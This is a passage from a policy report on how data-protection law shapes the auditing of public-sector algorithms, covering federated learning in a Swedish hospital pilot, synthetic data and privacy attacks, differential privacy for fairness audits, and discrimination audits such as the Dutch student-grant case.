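With federated learning, each agency still trains the model on its claimants' files, so it still needs a legal basis for that training. The method would not have helped NAV, whose problem was training on its own records.

The updates and the finished model may also contain personal data. The AEPD and EDPS warn against assuming that either is anonymous and call for an assessment in each case. They add that reconstructing records from updates is complicated and works for only a fraction of the training data. Federated learning therefore carries less risk than sending whole files, but the project is still subject to the GDPR.

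In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation* for consultation. Under the draft, information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has more background knowledge. A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Technical measures and contracts that restrict access can help, but are not enough by themselves. Anonymising personal data also needs its own legal basis, so an agency can't justify training a shared model merely by promising an anonymous result.

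Brännvall and colleagues conclude that a federated project needs two assessments, one of what the participants could learn about each other's records and one of what outsiders could learn from the finished model. They also warn that a failed attempt to re-identify people may only mean that the test was too weak. An auditor should therefore ask how the agencies know their test would have detected a leak.

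### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, examined a federated project in its first regulatory sandbox in autumn 2022. Two public healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days of a hospital stay. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them.

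IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) describes a design in which the providers would agree on the model's structure and variables, such as sex, age and length of stay. Each would train the model on its own patients for a set number of passes and send the parameters to a central server, which would combine them and return the result for another round. The providers set this up as a trial but did not use real patient data during the project. The pilot therefore provides a lot of information about the law but no evidence of how well such a model would predict readmissions.

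IMY first asked whether each provider could train on its own patients' data. Swedish law lets healthcare providers use patient data to develop and assure the quality of care. The legislative history, part of which dates from the mid-1990s, doesn't mention AI, but IMY thought the meaning of quality work could change with technology. The National Board of Health and Welfare took a similar view. IMY concluded that the providers appeared to have a legal basis. The Norwegian authority had been much more hesitant about general wording in the NAV case.

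The second question was whether the providers would disclose patient data to each other by exchanging parameters. IMY could not rule this out. A provider with the combined model and its own records might work out which patients were in the other's training data, or reconstruct some of their details. The providers thought this would take specialist knowledge, deliberate intent and a couple of weeks of work, and might still fail. IMY still thought the exchange could count as a disclosure. It stressed that this conclusion would not apply to every form of federated learning, and suggested studying simpler models, less intensive training and differential privacy.

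Such a disclosure might not be lawful. One Swedish authority must give another information on request, but only if the information isn't secret, and patient data generally are secret. IMY did not examine whether an exception to secrecy applied, so the providers still did not know whether they could lawfully disclose the data.

IMY also did not decide who was the controller for the central server. Two years later, *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) still treated the division of controller responsibilities as unresolved. Until the participants settle it, a patient or an auditor may not know which organisation is responsible for the combined model.

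*Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, by Brännvall, Linge and Östman, responds to IMY's report with experiments on models protected by added noise or by encryption. Encryption can hide the updates from the server, but both providers would still receive the combined model. With only two participants, each could subtract its own part, leaving the other's.

#### From the pilot to health services

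Regions run most of Sweden's public healthcare, and a parallel project tried federated learning in three of them. Halmstad University's *Federated learning and synthetic data generation* describes a plan to test training on heart-failure patients' data from several regions without the data leaving them. The project ran from August 2022 to March 2023. In its results, *Information-driven care*, published by Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, mentions federated learning "within a region". Training inside one region avoids the exchange between separate providers that worried IMY. The law may explain the narrower result, but so may the difficulty of connecting several regions' systems in eight months.

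A larger demonstrator followed from November 2023 to October 2025, with about 9.7 million kronor (roughly €0.9 million) from Vinnova. Vinnova's *System demo, Analysis, Resource efficiency, Data sharing, Privacy, Beneficial* reports that decentralised processing is technically feasible and can help meet the privacy requirements of the European Health Data Space, the EU's new framework for sharing health data, although a demonstrator is still some way from a model that hospitals use every day.

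### Whether data protection caused the choice

The Swedish pilot is better evidence for the critics than most of the purchases described earlier, because the providers' reason for choosing federated learning is on record. IMY wrote that they chose it largely to avoid giving each other access to patient data. The project team's account, *Improving Swedish healthcare ecosystem using Flower*, says that current legislation limits the joint use of data. It also says that Swedish data storage is highly fragmented, which would make pooling difficult under any law.

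The most important legal obstacle was Swedish secrecy law, which protects patients' privacy but is older than the GDPR and would remain in force without it. Much of the problem therefore does not come from the GDPR.

Regulators' advice may also influence agencies that could lawfully pool their data. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the ICO, the British regulator, says that such techniques can help organisations use less personal information and show that they have built in data protection from the start. *GuidaPA* (2026), a proposal for a public-administration chatbot, considers keeping all the data together on the government's own infrastructure, and notes that this fits the principle that public bodies should share data when their tasks require it, subject to legal limits. It still favours federated learning because the bodies then exchange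 only model updates. Federated learning looks like a preference here, since the proposal treats pooling as a possible design.

The two Swedish providers could not realistically have pooled their records under the law as it stood. If exchanging parameters might unlawfully disclose secret data, copying complete patient records would have been even harder to defend. They could have dropped the project, or each could have trained a separate model on its own patients, which IMY thought was probably lawful. Separate models would have been easier to inspect, because a single organisation would have held all the records, code and parameters for each one. But each would have been trained on fewer patients' records, and might not have predicted readmissions well enough to be useful.

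How much oversight is lost therefore depends on what federated learning is compared with. It makes inspection harder than training two separate models would, but it provides more training data. If the providers would otherwise have done nothing, there would have been no model to inspect. If parliament had allowed them to pool the records, choosing federated learning instead would have greatly weakened auditors' oversight.

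EU law is creating more ways to bring records together under supervision. Brännvall and colleagues point to Article 59 of the AI Act, which allows developers in an official AI sandbox to reuse personal data for certain systems that serve a substantial public interest. The data must stay in an isolated environment, and the developer must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Once sandboxes are available, an agency that chooses federated learning should explain why it couldn't use one.

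### Ways to recover some of the oversight

The three benefits agencies could assemble a shared test set of a few hundred claims and run every new version of the model on it. A drop in accuracy after a round would show that something went wrong. To create the set, they would have to disclose some real claims to each other or use artificial ones that may not contain the same problems. The test also wouldn't identify the agency responsible. The AEPD and EDPS suggest adding one site's parameters and checking whether the combined model improves, but this requires the separate updates. Secure aggregation hides those updates, but the coordinator could repeat the round without the first agency and get 0.70. It could then use the two totals to calculate what the first agency had sent, so the check would remove the protection that the masks provide. The agencies should agree in advance who may order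 such a check, and when.

An auditor can also have each agency run the auditor's program on its own files and return a confusion matrix for each group of claimants. Adding up these counts gives the same totals as a pooled file would, as long as the agencies define errors the same way and few people appear in more than one set of records. The first agency's results would probably stand out, since the model would often disagree with its faulty labels. However, the auditor needs permission and technical help at all three agencies, and would need ten times as much for a network of thirty hospitals. The auditor should also choose the tests. Brännvall and colleagues cite a study of regulatory sandboxes that found that developers who select their own tests have a conflict of interest, because they can make a system look good by leaving tests out.

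Signed logs require fewer resources. Each agency records which code it ran, which version of its data it used and what it sent, and adds a digital signature that exposes any later change. *PoCoFL* (2026), a proposed system for checking federated training against agreed policies, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act call for this kind of technical evidence. A log could help an auditor trace the −4.0 to the first agency, but it would not show that the labels were wrong. If the agencies keep every update for later audits, they may also be storing personal data, and the GDPR limits how long they can do so.

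Cryptographic proofs can show, without revealing the updates, that the coordinator followed a stated procedure. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs that outsiders can check to show that the coordinator left out updates that pointed in an unusual direction and combined the rest correctly. A filter like this could well exclude the −4.0, and the combined coefficient would then be 0.70. But an agency's update may also be unusual because its claimants are, for instance if many do seasonal work. Excluding that agency would make the model less accurate for those people, and the proof would still correctly confirm that the coordinator had followed the procedure.

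Such a proof can be quick to check. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes routine proofs of 10 to 100 kilobytes that take under ten seconds to check. Proving that each site trained its model properly is much harder. According to *OPFL* (2026), such proofs still require a lot of computation for neural networks and are hard to scale up, and an auditor would need the raw records to repeat the training. *OPFL* proposes repeating only a sample of the training steps, using a method that keeps the data hidden. A claims model with forty variables should take much less computation to check than a large neural network, but a small agency would still need a specialist to set up the system.

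A simpler proof shows only that a hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit. A limit of 1 would have blocked the −4.0 update. But *PoCoFL* warns that harmful updates can stay within such limits, and so can honest mistakes. If the labelling error had produced −0.8, the first agency would have passed the check and the combined coefficient would have been 0.55 instead of 0.65. Someone would have to go to the first agency and compare a sample of its labels with the original claims to find a mistake like that.

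## Using synthetic or reduced data in place of real records

The benefits agency may have to supply claims data to a programmer testing a new application form, a developer training the claims model, and an auditor checking that model for discrimination. In each case, it could reveal less by supplying synthetic data, a smaller sample, fewer variables, or counts with random noise added instead of the real files. The programmer would lose almost nothing. The developer may produce a worse model. The auditor may conclude that a discriminatory model is fair, which can be worse than having no audit because the agency can then cite the result.

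### Testing software

A programmer who wants to know whether the form accepts a claimant with two addresses can test it with a record of an invented person. Using real people's data is risky. In 2019, the Norwegian Confederation of Sport was testing a move of its database to the cloud when an error left personal data about 3.2 million people, including 486,447 children, exposed on the internet for 87 days. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), the Norwegian authority fined the confederation €125,000. It found no legal basis for testing with these records, since synthetic data, or at least far fewer records, would have been enough. The same rule applies to public agencies.

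Norwegian agencies have an easy alternative to real records in the tax administration's synthetic population register. Skatteetaten's *Syntetisk Folkeregister* describes it as a representative selection of fictitious people with simulated events. The national health network uses the same fictitious people in its own test environment, according to NHN's *test and test environment*. The tax administration adds 80 to the month in each fictitious identity number, so someone "born" in March has the month 83 and can't be confused with a real person. Norway's data-protection authority gave the project its prize for privacy by design, according to Digdir's *Gjev pris til Tenor testdatasøk*.

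Auditors lose nothing when this test uses fictitious people, because testing whether two computer systems can exchange records would not show how a model treats claimants, even with real records. It also hardly matters that the tax administration's description gives no measure of how representative its test people are.

### How a generator learns from real records

These test people are of little use for training a claims model, because nobody knows how often their claims would contain errors. The developer needs a generator, a program that learns the statistics of real files and uses them to produce new records. Training one requires real data, as ICO's *Synthetic data* points out. An agency with no legal basis for training a model on its closed files may therefore have none for training a generator on them.

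Suppose the agency's file contains 5,000 claims from each of two groups, and its model flagged 600 claims in one group and 400 in the other. The rates are 12 and 8 per cent, a gap of 4 percentage points. The simplest generator learns each column separately. It records that half the claims come from each group and that the model flagged 10 per cent of all claims. It then draws each artificial claim's group and flag independently. Each column in the synthetic file is accurate, but the gap is lost because the model appears to have flagged about 10 per cent of both groups.

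Better generators also model how columns are related. Hittmeir, Ekelhart and Mayer describe three common ones. The Synthetic Data Vault estimates each column's distribution and the correlations between columns from the original data. DataSynthesizer uses a Bayesian network, which links columns that help predict each other. Synthpop uses decision trees. Other generators are neural networks, sometimes trained in pairs in which one network produces records and the other classifies records as real or synthetic.

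Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) explain in *Synthetic Data* that a generator only approximates the original data, and that in neural-network generators the training process determines which features they preserve. A 4-point difference in flagging is a weak statistical relationship compared with, say, the one between rent and household size. A generator that can keep only the strongest relationships may well drop the flagging difference, even though the auditor needs it most.

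Synthetic data is less accurate for small groups than for large ones. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) uses records of defendants scored by COMPAS, an American system for predicting reoffending. Its example table contains 1,465 white women and 8 Asian women. A generator can learn very little about Asian women from eight records. If it also adds noise to protect privacy, an error of five people would barely change the count of white women but would be more than half the count of Asian women.

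### How artificial records can reveal real people

Suppose one claimant has a rare disease and nine children. If the generator reproduces her record closely, someone who knows her may be able to tell from the synthetic file that she claimed disability support. Leaving her out protects her privacy better, but then an auditor can't see how the model treats people like her.

Stadler and colleagues tested this with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker who already knows a person's details tries to work out whether that person was in the original data. Generators without explicit privacy protection left people with unusual records exposed. Formal protection reduced the risk but made the data much less useful, and nobody could predict which patterns would survive. Implementation flaws in the existing software for two protected generators also violated their formal privacy guarantee.

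Generators have improved since then, but the conflict remains. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine types of generator on 48 datasets and found that higher-quality synthetic data leaked more. Common privacy checks, which measure how similar the synthetic records are to real ones, were only weakly related to how well the attacks worked. A supplier's assurance that no synthetic record is too similar to a real one is therefore poor evidence of privacy.

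*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to attack synthetic-data generators trained on transactions from a Czech bank. Contestants received a set of real records and had to work out which half the generator had been trained on. Without access to the generator, the best team identified 25 per cent of the training records while wrongly picking 10 per cent of the others. Random guessing would have found 10 per cent of the training records. With access, the best team found 46 per cent.

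These figures show a leak, but the even split makes the attack look more useful than it would often be in practice. If only one in ten candidates had been in the training data, about 22 per cent of the 25 per cent attack's picks would have been correct. The contestants also had practice models trained in the same way as the targets, which a real attacker might lack.

The risk also depends on the type of generator. *FERMI* (2026) found in its tests that generators that work directly on the table were considerably more vulnerable than one that first compresses the records. A lawyer or an auditor can therefore tell little about the risk from the word "synthetic" on a file.

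This makes the legal status of such files uncertain. NHN states that its synthetic test people are not personal data and fall outside the GDPR. That is easier to accept for invented people than for the output of a generator trained on medical files. The EDPS recommends checking that such output is not personal data. Vallevik, Befring and colleagues (2025), in *Processing of synthetic data in AI development for healthcare*, argue that uncertainty about applying the GDPR creates an administrative burden that limits the benefits of synthetic data. The claimant with nine children could alone make the whole file personal data under the standard in the EDPB's draft on anonymisation.

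### Training a model on synthetic records

Synthetic data can help developers who don't yet know which data they need. Alstadsæter, Ulloa and Aanestad (2025) report in *Fra visjon til virkelighet* that workshop participants from Norwegian tax, welfare, health and police bodies considered synthetic or pseudonymised data useful early in a project. A team could start with a narrow dataset and ask for more detail only when it could show a need. Synthetic data works well for writing and debugging code but less well for choosing variables, because the generator may have lost the relationship that makes a variable useful.

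The British medicines regulator has produced several synthetic datasets through its research data service, and CPRD (2023) lists training and improving algorithms among their uses. It also acknowledges that it is unclear when such data count as personal data. In Australia, WA Department of Health's *Synthetic data* promotes artificial datasets as a "privacy-safe alternative" that mimics the patterns in real health information, but its introduction gives no figures for either the privacy or the resemblance. ICO notes that Britain's Office for National Statistics has proposed a scale that rates synthetic data by resemblance to the original, purpose and disclosure risk. Such a rating helps users choose between datasets, but it doesn't show whether a dataset preserves a particular difference between two groups.

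To measure how much performance is lost by using synthetic data, a developer can train one model on synthetic records and another on real ones, as Hittmeir and colleagues recommend. The developer should then test both models on real claims that were not used to train them or the synthetic data generator. If the model trained on real records finds 75 of 100 incorrect claims and the other finds 60, using synthetic records means missing 15 more. The agency should also compare the models separately for each group, since a small overall loss can hide a large one in a group of a few hundred people.

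Training a model on synthetic data makes it easier to audit in some ways and harder in others. The agency may be able to share the whole training set with an auditor, which it could rarely do with real claims. But if the model treats a group badly, the auditor has to find out whether the original files or the generator caused the problem, and can't do that from the synthetic records alone.

### What poorer data do to an audit

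The most thorough test of reduced data in auditing is the simulation by Zaccour and colleagues. Their reoffending model used data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and covered the three years after release. Their model of public health insurance coverage used data on 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. The researchers trained each model on 70 per cent of the records, audited it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

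The full audit gave a baseline range for the racial disparity in each model's predictions. The researchers then made the audit data worse in various ways and checked how often the new estimates fell within that range. The original disparities were fairly small, so the researchers also created versions with large disparities by assigning 95 per cent of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

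They simulated three levels of access, all of which have parallels in real audits:

- **Confusion matrices only.** The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only these when it examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
- **Individual records with the model's predictions.** The news organisation ProPublica had these for COMPAS.
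- **Individual records without predictions.** The auditor has to build a replica of the model. The French group La Quadrature du Net did something similar with a family-benefits algorithm, using invented profiles because it had no real records.

#### Fewer records, variables and values

Cutting the sample by 70 per cent left 68 per cent of the estimates within the baseline range. Most of the other estimates would not have misled an auditor about a strongly biased model. Small disparities were harder to detect. When the true gap was 7 points, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people showed the gap in the wrong direction, as did a quarter of samples of 500.

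Removing variables does not harm these measures if the file already contains the model's predictions, because the auditor only has to count them. It matters when the auditor must run the model on incomplete records. Estimates for the reoffending model became unreliable after the researchers removed five to seven of the least important variables, and for the health model after only two or three. Losing a single important variable could hide a large disparity. An auditor who has never seen the full list of variables may not notice that one is missing.

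Blank fields distorted the estimates surprisingly badly when they affected only one group. With 1 per cent of the disadvantaged group's values missing from the five most important variables, 72 per cent of the estimates stayed within the baseline range, but only 25 per cent did for auditors working with a replica. The blanks could make a fair model look biased or a biased one look fairer. A benefits agency could realistically face this problem, since people with unstable housing or poor command of the language probably leave more of the form empty.

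Replicas otherwise worked about as well as the original model for the same number of audited people, but the auditor needs extra records to train the replica. For the reoffending data, reaching 90 per cent agreement with the baseline would have required about 160 per cent more records.

#### Synthetic records

Synthetic data did much worse. The researchers produced 100 synthetic samples with each of four generators. Wherever the real data showed a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. In data from PrivBayes, a generator with formal privacy protection, the groups appeared to be treated equally whether the real disparity was small or large. Data from the other three showed some of the disparity. In the detailed results, which cover three of the generators, at most 8 per cent of estimates fell within the baseline range, and less than 1 per cent did when the disparity was large.

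Sample size does not explain this, because the synthetic reoffending samples had 7,500 records, almost as many as the full audit set. An auditor would have been far better off with a random 30 per cent of the real records than with a full-sized synthetic file.

The study is limited to two American datasets, models that give a yes-or-no prediction, comparisons between two racial groups, and four generators. The large disparities were artificial. The simulated auditors knew everyone's race and true outcome, which real auditors often don't, so the results are optimistic in that respect. Zaccour and colleagues expect audits of smaller subgroups, such as women from one minority, to need even better data.

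### Adding noise to real counts

Auditors fared much better with noisy counts of real people. Differential privacy adds measured random noise so that any published result is almost as likely with a given person's record as without it. The two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e raised to the power of a chosen number, epsilon. That factor is 1.01 when epsilon is 0.01 and 1.65 when it is 0.5, but about 22,000 when it is 10, so a formal guarantee can be nearly worthless.

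For a simple count, the agency can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε people. In the earlier example, 600 people were flagged in one group of 5,000 and 400 in the other. If the group sizes are public and ε is 0.5, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. The agency might publish 603 and 398, a gap of 4.1 percentage points instead of 4.

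The errors in the two counts are independent, so the standard deviation of the noise in the gap is:

√2 × (√2/ε) / 5,000 = 2 / (5,000 × ε)

| Epsilon | Noise in each count | Noise in the gap, groups of 5,000 | Noise in the gap, groups of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 141 people | 4 points | 40 points |
| 0.05 | 28 people | 0.8 points | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8 people | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |

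With epsilon at 0.01, the noise is as large as the gap, so the published figures would reverse the gap's direction about one time in seven. With epsilon at 0.5, the noise is negligible. If the same model scored another 5,000 people from each group, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 0.6 points, more than seven times as much as the noise would. In groups this large, an agency can protect claimants with almost no effect on the audit's results.

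The simulations produced similar results. Noisy confusion matrices remained reliable unless epsilon was below 0.05 or the sample was smaller than about 5,000. With 1,000 people, epsilon had to be at least about 0.5. These thresholds are rough. In the published results for small disparities, the figures for samples of 5,000 and 1,000 are identical, which looks like a copying error.

Each additional noisy table about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee, so 20 tables with an epsilon of 0.5 each can add up to a total epsilon of 10. The agency therefore has to decide early which comparisons matter most, and Zaccour and colleagues recommend consulting independent researchers about this. Like other aggregate results, noisy counts also can't show what caused the 4-point gap.

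### Studies that are more optimistic

Yuan and Wang are more favourable to synthetic data. They propose that an auditor who receives real records should create a differentially private synthetic version, delete the originals and use the synthetic file to audit future models. They tested this on three datasets and concluded that synthetic data generally preserve fairness measures, because the average difference from the real values was below 0.1 for every model.

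Their detailed results support this much less than the average suggests. On American census data, one model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates that differed by 19.3 points, but in the synthetic data the difference was 1.1 points. The six real disparities they measured for this model averaged 9.2 points, or 0.092, so a synthetic file that showed no disparity would also have passed the test.

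On COMPAS, the synthetic data reduced the gap in positive predictions between women and men from 13.1 to 8.1 points but increased the gap in false positives from 2.5 to 8.0. Synthetic data can therefore also create an apparent disparity, a point Zaccour and colleagues did not emphasise. On the third dataset, which covers diabetes, the real and synthetic values were close, but no real gap exceeded 2.2 points.

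Yuan and Wang also found that accuracy improved when they set the generator to preserve the relationship between sex and the true outcome. This remedy is promising, but it requires the auditor to know in advance which relationships will matter. A generator set to preserve differences between men and women may still erase a difference between older and younger women.

*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) provides better evidence that synthetic data can be useful in audits. It considers auditors who can query a model, such as one for approving loans, but have no test data with demographic details. Its method builds a complete synthetic test set, which produced fairness measures that closely matched those from real data. Even an imperfect test set may help an auditor who would otherwise have no demographic data.

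These findings can all be true if a synthetic file's accuracy depends on the generator, the dataset and the disparity being measured. In that case, an auditor who has only the synthetic file can't tell whether it is accurate. Someone has to compare it with the real records, and if the agency can do that, it can usually also publish noisy counts from those records.

### Whether the law required the substitute

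The law pushes agencies hardest towards artificial data in software testing, where using it hinders inspection least. The Norwegian fine shows that using real records without need can be unlawful, and the proposed rule for the Housing Bank suggests the same. Even in testing, the law is not the only motive, as the tax administration also wants its synthetic register to make testing more efficient.

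The legal pressure is less direct in model training. Participants in the Norwegian workshops said that data minimisation was seldom the main obstacle. Lawyers tended to refuse when a project team could not explain why it needed a large dataset, and better cooperation between lawyers and developers might have changed their answer. Western Australia's health department promotes synthetic data for privacy reasons although the GDPR does not govern its ordinary work, so repealing the GDPR would probably not end the practice.

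The GDPR gives an agency little reason to insist on synthetic records for audits. As Zaccour and colleagues point out, data minimisation requires data to be "adequate" for their purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. Synthetic records are not adequate if an auditor cannot use them to detect the disparity they are looking for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, under the AI Act's new Article 4a, a provider may use real special category data to counter bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would not achieve that aim. The simulations are good evidence that such data often would not achieve it.

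Agencies may still refuse to share real data on privacy grounds. Zaccour and colleagues mention that journalists at Lighthouse Reports could compare only how often a model flagged each group, because the data holder withheld the true outcomes, citing privacy. In such a case, data protection is the recorded reason for the weaker audit. Whether the law required the refusal depends on whether the agency could have offered counts with added noise or supervised access instead.

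### What to use, and what an auditor should ask for

An agency should test software with records of invented people by default. If a fault appears only with real records, the agency can use the few that reproduce it and document why it needed them.

Synthetic training data are suitable for early development. Before the model affects anyone, the agency should test it on real claims that were not used to build either the model or the synthetic-data generator. If the agency has no legal basis even for that test, it does not know how well the model works and should not deploy it.

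The agency should give the auditor real records in a secure research environment, or noisy counts if the auditor only needs to compare rates. A synthetic file can help the auditor write and debug the analysis before running it on the real records, but nobody should declare a model fair based on synthetic data alone.

An auditor who receives altered data should ask for a written account of the changes. For a reduced file, the account should give the original number of people in each group, how the agency selected the sample, which variables it removed, and how many values are missing for each group. For noisy counts, it should give the group sizes, the epsilon for each table, and the total epsilon across all tables. For synthetic data, the auditor also needs to know which real records the generator used, its version and settings, which relationships it was set to preserve, and the results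 of several different privacy attacks. Ward and colleagues recommend reporting the most successful attack, because no single attack works best on every dataset.

The agency should share some of this information only with the auditor. Ward and colleagues advise against publishing details of the generator because they can help an attacker. The public may therefore learn less about how the agency made a synthetic file than about how it counted real claims.

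The most useful document is a short table comparing the real and synthetic data on the rates the auditor plans to study, with a little noise added to the real figures. If a gap is about 4 points in the real data but 1 point in the synthetic data, the auditor knows before starting that the synthetic file is unsuitable.

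## Checking for discrimination when sensitive data are restricted

An auditor with access to real claims can compare how a model treats men and women, or young and old people, because the agency's files contain sex and date of birth and the GDPR does not count either as special category data. Ethnic origin is harder to study. A benefits agency rarely needs it to decide a claim, so under the data minimisation principle the agency should not collect it, and Article 9 restricts its use if the agency has it anyway. But checking whether the model flags one ethnic group more often than another requires someone to know who belongs to which group. NAV had a similar problem when it wanted to test its sick-leave model with information that the model did not use.

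### How a model can disadvantage a group it has no data on

Leaving ethnic origin out of a model prevents direct discrimination, in which an agency treats two otherwise identical claimants differently because of their origin. The agency can still discriminate indirectly if it applies an apparently neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

Suppose the benefits agency's model uses only postcodes. It flags 4 per cent of claims from the north of a city and 14 per cent from the south.

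| Area | Majority claims | Flagged | Minority claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4,000 | 160 | 1,000 | 40 |
| South | 1,000 | 140 | 4,000 | 560 |
| Total | 5,000 | 300 (6%) | 5,000 | 600 (12%) |

Within each area, the model flags both groups at the same rate. Overall, a minority claimant is twice as likely to face a check, because most minority claimants live in the south. The postcode acts as a proxy, partly standing in for ethnic origin. Deleting ethnic origin from the data can't close the gap, because the model never used it. Deleting the postcode might close it, unless the model finds the same pattern in rents or the language of the form. An agency that knows only the two area rates can't fill in the rest of the table, so it can't tell whether deleting the postcode has helped.

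The gap alone does not make the model unlawful. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that EU law accepts such a disadvantage if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The agency would have an argument if errors really were three and a half times as common in the south. It would need random checks to show this, because caseworkers who mostly check the south will mostly find errors there.

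### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether students with a grant for living away from home lived at the address they had given. It gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180. Vocational education, a young age and an address close to the parents' home all raised the score. Staff then went through the list and chose whom to visit. DUO did not record students' migration background, according to Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*.

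Outsiders who suspected discrimination had little evidence. Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that one student accused of fraud noticed that the same email had gone to 29 others, most of them from ethnic minorities. In two cases that reached court in 2021 and 2022, lawyers told DUO, the Dutch student finance body, that they were worried about ethnic profiling. In June 2023 journalists reported that DUO accused students from minorities noticeably more often than others. Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* reports that the education minister then suspended the algorithm and switched to random checks.

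The ministry also hired the consultancy PwC, which used migration figures for whole postcodes and could not establish with full certainty that DUO had treated similar cases the same way. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, but Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the evidence at that time still rested on surnames and assessments.

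DUO had meanwhile asked Statistics Netherlands, which knows where residents and their parents were born, to count the students in each group. The request covered 1,401 groups, defined by factors such as education, age, distance from the parents and the outcome of a home visit. Statistics Netherlands worked in a secure environment, rounded its counts to the nearest ten and published nothing on groups of fewer than ten people. Neither DUO nor the auditors learned the origin of any individual student.

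Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses these counts, mainly for the 248,650 students who had the grant in February 2014. About 22 per cent of them had a non-European migration background (they or a parent had been born outside Europe). Compared with students of Dutch origin, these students were labelled high-risk by the score 2.0 times as often, selected by staff for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. The government later announced a €61 million compensation plan.

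DUO's score would have been easy to inspect at most of the levels of access described earlier, because it used three variables and a table of points that any official could read. But nobody could have seen the twofold difference in that table, because it depended on where students from different backgrounds lived and studied. Much of the disparity also arose after the algorithm had finished, so an auditor who tested only the algorithm would have missed it. Among students the score had already labelled high-risk, staff chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and noted that work instructions, such as one that exempted student houses from visits, could have had this effect.

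The counts could not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO found much of the misuse in this group, but it had also checked this group far more, and its random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small to answer the question. The office's categories were also limited, since it counts the grandchildren of immigrants as Dutch.

Data protection helps to explain why DUO had no figures of its own, but it is a poor explanation for the delay in getting them. The GDPR was the same in 2021 as in 2024, so DUO could probably have asked for the counts in 2021, when lawyers were already raising concerns.

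The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also used group counts, in the form of confusion matrices, in the childcare benefits case. These could serve as evidence because a claim of indirect discrimination begins with a difference between groups. Holstege and colleagues mention a Court of Justice ruling on a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80 per cent of whom were women. The student-grant auditors could also trace the difference to vocational education and short distances, because their counts covered those characteristics, which confusion matrices do not.

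### What fifty years of data minimisation did in the United States

American federal agencies have worked under a form of data minimisation since the Privacy Act of 1974. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a large-scale experiment. In January 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 13985 told agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups fairly. Gupta and colleagues read all 25 plans that agencies had filed in response, and 21 listed the lack of demographic data as a problem. Thirteen gave at most a partial or generic description of how the agency would get better data.

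Several laws make it hard for agencies to check for discrimination, each in a different way, though officials often blame "privacy". The Privacy Act mainly makes it hard to link records. An agency may collect only what it needs for its own tasks and may not pass a person's record to another agency without consent or an exception, and the Act has no explicit exception for measuring bias. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which is meant to spare the public from filling in forms, makes it hard to ask people directly. A new question typically needs public comment and approval from the White House budget office, a procedure that delayed a pilot to add race and ethnicity to some Medicare enrolment forms. An agency that guesses race from surnames, or has an official judge it by looking at the applicant, does not have to go through the procedures for linking records or adding a question. Together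 the two laws therefore favour methods that do not involve asking the person.

Other rules apply to particular programmes. Tax and census law restrict what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, can learn from the Census Bureau. Credit law forbids asking about race for many farm and small-business loans. Overall, legal barriers prevented four of the ten large agencies that Gupta and colleagues studied from collecting sensitive data for some or all of their programmes.

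The agriculture department banned visual guesses of race in 2011, but its customer database still required staff to enter a value as late as 2019. More than two-thirds of the race records in a $25 billion programme for farmers hit by tariffs came from employees' guesses. In an older survey of federal offices about linking data for any purpose, 47 of 79 respondents cited statutes that prohibit sharing, and 66 cited other regulations and policies. Agencies' own caution therefore seems to matter at least as much as statutes.

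Some privacy objections also seem to be a pretext for protecting other interests. Banks and employers cited privacy to oppose collecting data on loans and pay, even after regulators had proposed substantial protections. In contrast, almost all of the 531 responses to a public consultation on the order included requests for more demographic data.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 13985 and, in another order, directed agencies to end their equity action plans. Neither action resulted from the Privacy Act. A federal agency that does not measure racial disparities today lacks the data and is also no longer instructed to look for them.

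### What EU law permits since July 2026

A national law can supply the exception that Article 9 requires. Britain passed such a law in 2018, when it was still an EU member, allowing organisations to use sensitive data to promote or maintain equality of treatment. An agency in a country without a similar law is therefore limited partly by its own parliament, as NAV was in training its model.

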